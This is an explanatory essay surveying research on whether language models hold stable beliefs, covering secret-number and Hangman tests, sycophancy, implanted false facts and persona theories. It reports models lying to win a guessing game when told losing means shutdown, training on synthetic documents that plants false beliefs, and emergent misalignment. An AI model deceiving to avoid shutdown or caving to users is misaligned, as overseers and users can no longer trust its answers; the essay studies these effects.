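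Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, looked for such a state in 17 models from 2024 and 2025. In each conversation, the user asked the model to think of a secret number from 1 to 10, the model confirmed that it had one, and the user asked a single question, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" They asked about each number 200 times, always in a new conversation.

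Suppose the model fixes a number $x$ before it receives the question and answers honestly. Then it says yes to question $i$ exactly when $x=i$, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(\text{yes}\mid\text{question }i)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(x=i)=1.$$

The numbers don't have to be equally likely. If a model picks seven 60% of the time and three 40% of the time, it answers yes to the questions about those numbers at the same rates, and the probabilities of yes still add up to 1.

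Eleven of the 17 models had totals of 0.05 or less. Seven of them, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, never said yes in 2,000 conversations. Huang and colleagues attribute this to "no" being the safer answer to any one question, because a guess at a number from 1 to 10 is usually wrong. Each "no" is plausible alone, but together they rule out every number.

A total near 1 doesn't prove that the model picked a number, since a model that answers yes at random a tenth of the time also reaches 1. A model that had picked a number would total 1 for every range. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o totaled 1.085, but its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

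The same model's result is harder to dismiss at a temperature of 0.1. (Temperature is a setting that controls how often the program picks a token other than the most probable one.) Its total was then 0.985, of which seven contributed 0.895, as one would expect from somebody who picks seven about nine times in ten. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards seven, which people share, but the bias doesn't mean that the model made no choice. The test can't establish when the model made it, because a model that always chooses the same number would give the same answers whether it remembered its choice or made it again. It may have settled on seven when the user asked for a number, or seven may only have become the likeliest answer once the question mentioned it.

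Favourites of this kind are still common. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models, some as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for single words. They answered "oak" to "Name a tree" 95% of the time and "serendipity" to "Pick a word" 46% of the time. The models wrote their choices down, so the census shows only how predictable a secret choice might be.

### Changing answers in newer models

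In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly pick one of ten numbers and answer yes-no questions about it. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had picked. Most of the models ran at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most probable token. The reported number still changed in 17% of turns for Seed-1.6, a model from ByteDance, and in every turn for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Luo and colleagues interpret this as drift in the model's internal belief.

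Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that there may have been no belief to drift. The question about the number is new text and puts the model in a new state. Shkolnikov told two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later, they spread their answers over all ten options, and repeated questions produced the same sort of drift. When the prompt stated the secret choice, both models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared. They also kept to a choice of their own in about 99% of cases once it had been sampled and added to the conversation.

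Training can also make a choice that is not written down more stable. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to keep its later probabilities close to its first ones, and the share of turns in which its chosen number changed fell from 37% to 14%. But the number still changed at least once in 95% of games.

### A game of 250 questions

In a longer game, having no fixed choice seems to lead models to contradict themselves. Huang and colleagues had a model think of one of 60 objects and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. The model lost if no object could fit all its answers, for instance if it said its object was heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat. GPT-4o mini lost all 200 games, while GPT-4o finished 13.5% of them without such a contradiction.

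Huang and colleagues then stated the secret object in the prompt at every step, so GPT-4o no longer had to remember it. Its pass rate rose only to 21%. Giving it the correct rankings of the objects but not the secret lowered the rate to 3%, and giving it both raised it to 27.5%. These results don't support their conclusion that the main bottleneck is keeping the secret in mind. If it were, stating the object should have prevented most of the contradictions, but 79% of games still ended in one.

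The game is also very strict. If every slip caused a contradiction, an error rate of just 0.6% per question would lower the pass rate to about 21%, since $0.994^{250}\approx0.22$. The rankings also place each object on only one of the five scales, so a model whose object is a guitar still has to work out whether a guitar is denser than plastic, and its answers have to be consistent with that 100 questions later.

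In their third test, the model is told to think of four numbers and follow a card-trick routine of copying, moving and removing them. One number is set aside early, and the last one left always matches it. Most models failed when they had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, succeeded in all 150 trials. This doesn't show that R1 had kept four numbers in mind, because the trick works for any four numbers, and a model can invent them after the final question and run through the whole routine then.

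### The Hangman theorem

In Hangman, one player thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, try to prove that an ordinary chatbot can't be the player with the word. They consider an agent whose replies depend only on the public conversation, possibly with some randomness, and set two requirements:

- Until the guesses have narrowed the word down to one, the conversation must leave at least two words possible.
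- Every reply must be correct for one fixed secret word.

Their theorem is that no such agent can guarantee both. Suppose the board shows "c _ t", so that "cat" and "cot" both remain possible, and the player guesses A. Let $H$ be the conversation so far, $g$ the guess, $s$ the secret word and $\pi$ the agent's probabilities for its reply. To be consistent, the agent needs

$$\pi(\text{yes}\mid H,g)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } s=\text{cat}\\0&\text{if } s=\text{cot.}\end{cases}$$

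But $H$ and $g$ are the same in both cases, so $\pi$ is the same too, and it can't be both 1 and 0. Answering at random doesn't help, because the reply has to be certain in each case.

An agent could choose "planet" as its secret word in every game. After a few guesses, other six-letter words usually still fit the board, so the agent meets the first requirement. All its replies are correct for "planet", so it also meets the second. It needs no private memory, because its weights contain the rule to always choose "planet".

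The agent that always plays "planet" is a counterexample to the theorem as worded. The proof makes a stronger assumption than the second requirement, namely that the secret could have been either "cat" or "cot" after exactly the same conversation, and that the agent would have answered correctly either way. This agent's secret could not have been different, so the proof does not apply to it. The theorem therefore covers only secrets that could have been different after the same conversation.

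An agent could derive its word from the player's opening message, for example by choosing "planet" if the message has an even number of letters and "jungle" if it has an odd number. The word would then vary from game to game, and the agent could work it out again at every turn. Anyone who knows the rule or has a copy of the agent could work it out too, though this hardly matters in a game with a friend.

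### Forking the conversation

Baldelli and colleagues also tested real models, in Hangman and in a game where the model plays a patient with a secret illness. After four turns, they made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in the others they asked about candidates that fitted the answers so far ("Is the secret word…?"). The model passed if it said yes to the secret it had revealed, said no to the other candidates, and had not given the secret away earlier.

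The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed, first with only the public conversation and then with private notes. A separate step rewrote these notes after each reply, and the player never saw them.

| Model | Hangman, public only | Hangman, private notes | Illness, public only | Illness, private notes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 76 | 2 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 98 | 26 | 96 |
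| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 92 | 12 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 100 | 14 | 56 |

Keeping all the model's earlier reasoning worked about as well in Hangman (82% to 98%) but took roughly ten times as many tokens. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of the conversation, scored at most 14% in Hangman because the word had never been in the conversation. But even with notes, Qwen3 32B did badly at the illness game and often revealed the illness.

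An agent that always played "planet" would have passed this test. "Planet" was the word GPT-OSS 120B revealed most often, but without notes the model failed 88% of its Hangman games, often by saying yes to several words. Having a favourite word is evidently not enough to pass if the model doesn't also use it to answer each new question.

A model can also deny every candidate for reasons unrelated to memory. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the game in which the model had to write its chosen object in every reply. With no threat in the prompt, none of the three models denied every candidate. When told that losing meant being shut down, Qwen3 235B denied them all in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did.

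### Where chance enters

The key-value cache can carry a choice forward before the model writes it down, as with Claude's planned rhyme. But the same text gives the same cache, apart from small rounding differences between runs.

Shkolnikov applies this to the number game. Someone could play it many times, each time keeping the temperature at 0 until the model replies "DONE", then raising it and asking for the number. The answers may include any number from 1 to 10, although the model is in the same state every time before the last question. Chance enters only when the program samples the answer, so the model can't have chosen the number earlier.

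A random choice must therefore leave a trace in some token. Selecting one of ten equally likely numbers takes $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits of randomness, and a reply that has to be "DONE" supplies none. A freer reply could supply them without mentioning a number. For example, the model could sample one of ten greetings and use it to determine the number, though the user couldn't tell from the greeting which number that was.

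A model may make a choice late even when the text determines it. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) examines models that must answer from one of two conflicting documents. While a Qwen model was forming its answer, a direction in its activations separated the two choices almost perfectly (0.994, where 0.5 is chance). Probes at the end of the prompt did much worse, which suggests the model hadn't clearly settled on a document by then.

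There is also direct evidence that models use their earlier activations as well as the words. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added a pattern of activation for "bread" at positions before the forced reply, the models accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the same pattern after the reply, during the question, had no similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

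If the models' answers had depended only on how well "bread" suited the sentence, changing their earlier activations should have made no difference. The models seem to compare the word with something like a record of what they were about to output. However, Lindsey had to insert the false record. In normal use the text determines that record too, so it can hold an intention that follows from the conversation but not the result of a random choice that was never written down.

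### Reasoning that the software discards

In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with Gemini 3, which displays a summary of its reasoning. It chose GALAXY in the first turn. When they asked whether the word contained an A, its reasoning referred to JUNGLE, and it answered no. The model had recorded its first choice in tokens. It lost the word because the software around it didn't make those tokens available in the next turn, not because of the transformer.

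For GPT-OSS, one of the two model families in the Hangman experiment, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but to keep it while the model is still using tools. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide that covers GPT-5.5, also describes conversations in which the visible text carries over without the reasoning. Storing the reasoning doesn't ensure that the model receives it in later turns. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes reasoning that persists on the company's servers, but a developer in the forum thread *Responses API Context Management* quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that the model doesn't receive reasoning from older turns even if a program sends it.

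Anthropic used to do much the same. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to Claude models up to version 4.5, explains that the system ignores reasoning from previous turns. Under the newer rule, described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude can use its earlier reasoning if the developer's program sends it back unchanged. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 among the models this covers and says their reasoning text is hidden by default. Such a model can choose a Hangman word in its reasoning and read it again at the next guess without showing it to the player. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the model sees more than the public conversation. If the program leaves the reasoning out, the model has no record of the word, as with Gemini. These rules are for programs that call the model directly, and consumer apps may follow different ones.

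## Whether beliefs survive pressure, long conversations and changes of role

A belief in the stronger sense has to last, and it should change in response to evidence but not insistence. Suppose someone is 99% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a friend says "I don't think that's right." The objection is weak evidence against the answer, because people object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. If this friend objects to 90% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones (invented numbers), Bayes' rule divides the odds by three, from 99:1 to 33:1, so the person should still be 97% sure. Someone who was only 60% sure should drop to 33% and change their answer. Hearing the same objection again adds little evidence, but a government website that named another city would add a lot.

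Someone with stable beliefs still changes an answer when the evidence warrants it, but not at every objection. A count of changed answers doesn't show which changes were mistakes.

### Debating and reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, and then asked the same question again. In one task, two models from different companies debated for ten rounds, each trying to convince the other. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In another, one model tried to persuade the other using a set technique, such as presenting relevant facts. In the remaining tasks, the models answered 51 political survey questions before and after reading up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive authors, or doing their own web research.

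The table shows the percentage of stated answers that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |

GPT-5's 54.7% is the share of its answers that changed, not how far its views moved. When it rated its agreement from 0 to 100, its ratings moved an average of 29 points away from its original side after a debate. The models also chose different actions after debates, in 40.6% of cases for GPT-5 and 40.0% for Claude, although far fewer of Claude's stated answers had changed.

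Some of these changes may have been reasonable. Moral dilemmas have good arguments on both sides, and ten rounds of debate could introduce a new one. Geng and colleagues also chose safety requests on which the two models initially disagreed, which made a change especially likely. Their main results don't include a comparison with asking the same question twice with nothing in between, which would show how much of the change was random.

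The results of the reading experiment are harder to explain as a response to good arguments. The researchers hid up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each survey question, but this didn't consistently reduce the change. After Grok 4 read conservative texts, between 83% and 90% of its answers on a smaller set of topics changed, however many sentences were hidden. The general outlook of a text seems to have affected the model even without the most relevant sentences. But the researchers selected those sentences by similarity of meaning, which could miss a relevant argument phrased differently.

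### Five plain facts

The case for instability would be stronger if models also gave up facts that nobody reasonably disputes. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested five:

- the Earth is round
- people landed on the Moon
- evolution is true
- Madrid is the capital of Spain
- 2 + 2 = 4

They wanted to know whether any of these is a core belief, meaning one that many other beliefs depend on. This is different from certainty. A person may be certain of what they had for breakfast, but few of their other beliefs would have to change if they were wrong. If 2 + 2 were not 4, all counting and measurement would be in doubt. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared such beliefs to hinges, which have to stay in place for a door to turn. The belief about Madrid is the least central of the five, as the researchers acknowledge.

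The researchers challenged each model over a conversation of up to 20 turns. They appealed to trust between the model and the user, raised general doubts about whether a language model can know anything, and used the model's earlier concessions against it. They gave no evidence against the fact itself. A model failed if it endorsed the false statement or explicitly suspended judgement. Admitting that it couldn't be certain did not count as failure.

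All eight models available in October 2025 failed on every fact, typically within three to eight turns. In February 2026, the researchers tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these rejected the appeals to trust that had worked on the earlier models and pointed out the flaws in the argument. Even so, the researchers eventually got each of them to give in.

Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted it as a failure if the model gave in during any run. A model that gave in once therefore gets the same mark as one that gave in every time, and the paper gives no failure rates. It also describes the procedure inconsistently, with conversations ending at the first failure in one place and continuing for all 20 turns in another. This makes it hard to tell how long the models held out or how often they later returned to the truth.

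The researchers expected anyone with core beliefs to be able to say something like "I can't answer your argument, but I still think the Earth is round." They observe that no model did this when it gave in, but that is true by definition, because a model that did so would not have given in. They also didn't test people in the same conversations. Most people would probably keep believing that 2 + 2 = 4, but some might say otherwise to end the conversation, or suspend judgement after a long argument for scepticism, as some philosophers have. The experiment does show that these models can stop asserting basic facts without being given any evidence against them.

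### How a belief fits with the others

In their work on truth probes, Dies and colleagues also measured how stable a model's belief is given its other beliefs. A model may be equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but its belief about Oslo is more fragile if it hasn't ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden.

For a statement $P$ that the model believes, they define graded belief stability as

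$$\gamma(P)=\frac{\text{number of statements }x\text{ for which }\Pr(P\mid x)>t}{\text{number of all statements }x},$$

where $x$ covers every other statement in the test that the model doesn't disbelieve. The threshold $t$ is the lowest probability that the probe gives to any statement it classes as believed.

Suppose $t$ is 0.6 and there are five statements the model doesn't disbelieve: that Paris is in France, Madrid is in Spain, Rome is in Italy, Oslo is in Norway, and Oslo is in Sweden. The belief that Oslo is in Norway might keep a probability of 0.95 given any of the first three, but fall to 0.2 given that Oslo is in Sweden. Its stability is then $3/4$. If the belief about Paris stays above 0.6 given each of the other four, its stability is 1.

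Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The probability of a statement on its own accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. The same statements also tended to be unusually fragile in different models.

To see whether this predicts behaviour, the researchers paired statements that a model believed about equally strongly but that differed in stability. The model judged each statement true or false, and a user then disagreed three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the probability of the model's first answer changed more for the less stable statement.

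The pattern is consistent, but the differences are small and uncertain. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations, and entirely below it in one. The measure of movement counts increases in confidence as well as decreases. Dies and colleagues add that high stability isn't always good, since a false belief that survived all contrary evidence would score well.

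### False facts put in by training

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines stable false beliefs. The researchers gave 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as an invented recent event in golf. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

They compared three methods. The first stated the false fact in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The second edited the weights that seemed to store the original fact. The third trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the false fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

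The researchers count a belief as deeply held if it affects answers to related questions, survives challenges and looks like genuine knowledge inside the model. One false fact they tested was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. Models that had learned a false fact from documents or from the prompt generally applied it in such tasks. Editing the weights to implant the fact worked badly.

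When another model argued against the false fact for four turns, models given the fact only in the prompt often abandoned it, while models trained on the documents usually kept it and often tried to persuade the other model. The trained models mostly kept it even when the researchers told them their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. In a separate test on the reasoning model Qwen3 32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

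The least plausible facts didn't hold up as well. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Probes could also distinguish most of the false facts from genuine knowledge, although not the most plausible ones. A later study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), trained models to accept facts from their prompts. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the models still gave up the beliefs under repeated objections.

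Slocum and colleagues found both stable and unstable beliefs in the same transformer, depending on how it acquired them. The stable beliefs were false, and the model kept them even when presented with arguments based on real contradictions. This is closer to stubbornness than to good judgement, although 40,000 documents that agreed with each other would also persuade many people.

### Why models give way

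Attention itself may cause instability, because everything in the context can affect the next token. Post-training may also contribute by rewarding agreement with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Or the model may have had no settled view to begin with and formed one during the conversation.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes better than most studies. It compares 13 versions of models from five families, taken before, during and after post-training. Versions within a family share an architecture and differ only in how much training they have had. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B."

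They measured how firmly a model held its answer by its lead over the suggested one:

$$\text{lead}=\ln\frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})}.$$

A suggestion's push is the amount by which it reduces this lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and the suggested one 0.20, a lead of 1.1. Another gives them 0.95 and 0.01, a lead of 4.6. A push of 2 changes the first model's answer but not the second's, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Post-training made the lead 2 to 20 times larger, so a model that changes its answers less often after post-training may simply be more confident.

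Models were open to suggestion before any post-training. The pretrained models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Even a sentence that only mentioned an option ("One of the listed options is B") made that option more likely, with between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. This supports the view that attention, or at least pretraining, explains the suggestibility, since words can influence an answer without giving any reason for it.

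By contrast, the tendency to give way in conversation came mostly from post-training. After a model answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The pretrained models mostly kept their answers, especially the firmest ones. After post-training, the models abandoned more than half of their least firm correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

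The reply "I think the answer is B", where B was a wrong option, had a much stronger effect. The post-trained models switched to the wrong answer on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. As in the example about Canberra, a sensible response would depend on how sure the model was, but for several models it hardly did. OLMo-2, an open model, gave up all of its firmest answers. Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than the same model did before post-training.

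The clearest comparison is between Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3, which started from the same pretrained weights. When the user named a wrong alternative, Llama abandoned nearly all of its firmest answers, while Tülu abandoned between a third and three quarters of its firmest answers, depending on the stage of training. The transformer's design can't explain that difference, because the two models have the same design.

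Yao and colleagues tested mostly small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models gave single-letter answers without reasoning first, and the user objected only once. The results therefore can't show how today's largest models behave in long conversations.

Human feedback plausibly explains some of this agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that people comparing responses were more likely to prefer those that matched the user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on such preferences increases sycophancy if agreeable responses are overrepresented among those that earn the highest rewards. But preference training doesn't always have this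 effect. Tülu gave way most after learning from example responses, and the preference training that followed made it firmer.

A suggestion also changes a model's answer more easily when the model has no settled view, but that can't be the whole explanation, because some models gave up answers to which they had assigned nearly all the probability. Attention doesn't force a model to agree with what it reads, either. The models that learned false facts from synthetic documents could attend to every objection and still kept their beliefs.

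Most of these experiments have no human comparison, but the ELEPHANT benchmark, which Yao and colleagues cite, has one. When giving advice, models protected a user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. This result concerns tact more than factual belief, since someone can spare a friend's feelings without changing their own mind.

### The model, the conversation or the character

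"The model's belief" could refer to several things. The same weights can produce a cautious assistant in one conversation and a flat-earther in a story, so if both count as one believer, that believer often contradicts itself.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, suggest describing a chatbot as playing a character. People can then say that the character "believes" or "deceives" without attributing to the model human characteristics it lacks, just as saying that a character in a play believes in ghosts doesn't imply that the actor does.

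The comparison with an actor is imperfect because an actor has their own beliefs when the play is over, and it isn't obvious that a language model has a self behind its characters. Dung and Thormann (2026) find that researchers use "roleplay" in many different and possibly contradictory ways, so two people who agree that a model is playing a role may disagree about what is playing it.

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes between playing a character and realizing one. Someone who pretends to be a doctor for an evening is only playing. If training gives a system a character's dispositions so thoroughly that they guide everything it says and does, it is more natural to call the character real, in whatever sense the system has a psychology at all. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users interact with "quasi-agents" that have "quasi-beliefs". A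 quasi-belief is what an interpretationist would call a belief, but the term leaves open whether the system has beliefs in a deeper sense.

Chalmers also has to say what these quasi-agents are. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) lists the candidates as the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual copy of the model, and a thread, or single continuing conversation. Hardware fits awkwardly because successive replies in one conversation can come from different machines, and one machine can serve many conversations. Chalmers prefers a virtual entity tied to the thread. On this view, a user with two open chats is dealing with two quasi-agents. Congdon thinks it is reasonable to ask where a quasi-agent is physically located, but that the question leads to a dead end.

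A third candidate for what holds the beliefs is the persona. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic compare a language model to an author. During pretraining, the model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting what people write requires some account of what they know and want. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. The researchers think attributing beliefs to the model may be a mistake, but attributing them to the Assistant is sensible, as it is for characters in a novel.

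Their theory predicts that a model learns from each training example what sort of character would behave that way. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and it also stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late 1870s and 1880s. The main connection between the two answers is the kind of person who would give them. In another experiment, training a model to write insecure code also led it to express a wish to harm people. This effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because following such a request is weak evidence about a programmer's character.

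Later work supports parts of the theory. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that training a model on stories about human characters could transfer their traits to the Assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that, early in pretraining, some directions in the activations already corresponded to character traits. The same directions still changed the behaviour of the finished models. But Marks and colleagues are unsure how much the theory explains. A model might also have goals or knowledge of its own that no character expresses.

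### Playing Darwin

If a model only plays a character, its internal representation of the truth should stay the same while its words change. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B play 15 historical roles, including Charles Darwin, and used truth probes on statements such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", a false claim that Darwin would have accepted.

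The simplest way the researchers produced a character was with a prompt describing it. They also trained models on 300 questions and answers in the character's voice, or used open character training, a fuller method that teaches a model a description of the character's outlook and then trains it on reflections about itself. *Open Character Training* (2025) introduced that method as a public counterpart to the character training that leading laboratories use for their assistants. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on harmful examples until the models became broadly malicious, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

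The table gives results for three kinds of training on Llama. The first column shows how far training moved false statements towards "true" on the probe's scale, where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. The second shows how often the model defended such a statement after the reply "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The third shows how often it relied on the statement when answering a related question.

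| Training | Movement on the probe | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions and answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A prompt alone made the model adopt the character's identity every time, but had little effect on its representation of truth. After training on questions and answers, the model similarly spoke as Darwin but usually dropped his mistaken beliefs when challenged. In both cases the model seems to have been playing a character, in Chalmers's sense, whereas open character training moved it some way towards realizing one.

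The evidence for realization is mixed. After open character training, the model defended its character's false beliefs most of the time, yet the probe's reading moved only an eighth of the way from false to true. The probe may have missed part of the change, or the model may have learned to defend statements it still represented as mostly false. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probes might track something related to truth rather than truth itself. The misalignment figures come from different statements, including denials of historical atrocities, so the rows aren't exactly comparable.

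Whether the model was unstable when it gave up the aether depends on whose belief it was. Darwin in 1882 would have been weak to abandon it at the first challenge, but a model with modern knowledge that was only playing Darwin was going back to the correct view. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) similarly says that a persona's values have to stay the same across situations but its behaviour can vary, just as someone may write formally at work and casually to friends.

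### When reasoning branches

Conversations can also differ because the model reasons differently in each one. In a later experiment, Smolin and Wilder tested whether a degree of belief belongs to the model's weights or to a single run. They gave a model a case, such as a game of Werewolf, and had it reason five times about how likely a player was to be the werewolf, without yet asking for a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning several times, asking for a probability each time.

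If the weights alone determined the belief, answers that followed the same reasoning should have been no more alike than answers that followed different reasoning. The researchers measured the difference with the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between branches of reasoning and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among answers in the same branch. It is 0 if the branch makes no difference and 1 if it determines the answer completely.

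The result was typically around 0.5, so about half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which branch the model had followed. The weights still mattered, since answers from one branch usually helped to predict decisions in another, though a branch's own answers generally predicted its decisions better. The test covered only two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

Branches of a conversation can give different probabilities for the same case. This is a kind of instability if the beliefs belong to the model's weights, which all the branches share. If each conversation has its own beliefs, the branches are more like jurors who heard the same evidence and thought about it differently. A change within a branch could even be a sign of good reasoning, if the model had noticed something relevant.

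The same choice affects how to interpret the other experiments. When a model agrees that the Earth is flat after a long argument, its weights don't change, and in a new conversation it will normally say the Earth is round. The model never lost its belief if beliefs belong to the weights, but it changed its mind for a bad reason if they belong to the conversation. Someone who attributes beliefs to the Assistant also has to decide whether the Assistant gave in or the user drew the model into playing a different character.

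None of the three candidates easily meets every condition for belief in the stronger sense. The weights persist across conversations, but they can't incorporate anything from them until the developer trains the model again. A conversation can incorporate new evidence, but that evidence is normally lost when the conversation ends. The Assistant appears in every conversation but doesn't remember in one what it learned in another. Products that save notes and add them to later prompts partly solve this problem. But the notes reach the model as text in its context, and Slocum and colleagues found that false facts were easiest to dislodge when supplied that way.
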